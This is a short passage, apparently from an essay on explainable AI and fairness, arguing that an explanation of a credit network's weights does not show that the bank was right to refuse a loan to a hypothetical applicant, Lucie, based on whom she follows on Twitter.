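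The explanation doesn't show that the bank was right to refuse Lucie. The bank might reply that people who follow such accounts repay less often. It would need repayment records to support this, because SmartCredit's weights show only how the network treats these people. Even if the records supported the bank's claim, Lucie could still object that whom she follows is none of a lender's business. She could say the same to a loan officer who had looked through her Twitter account and refused her for that reason.
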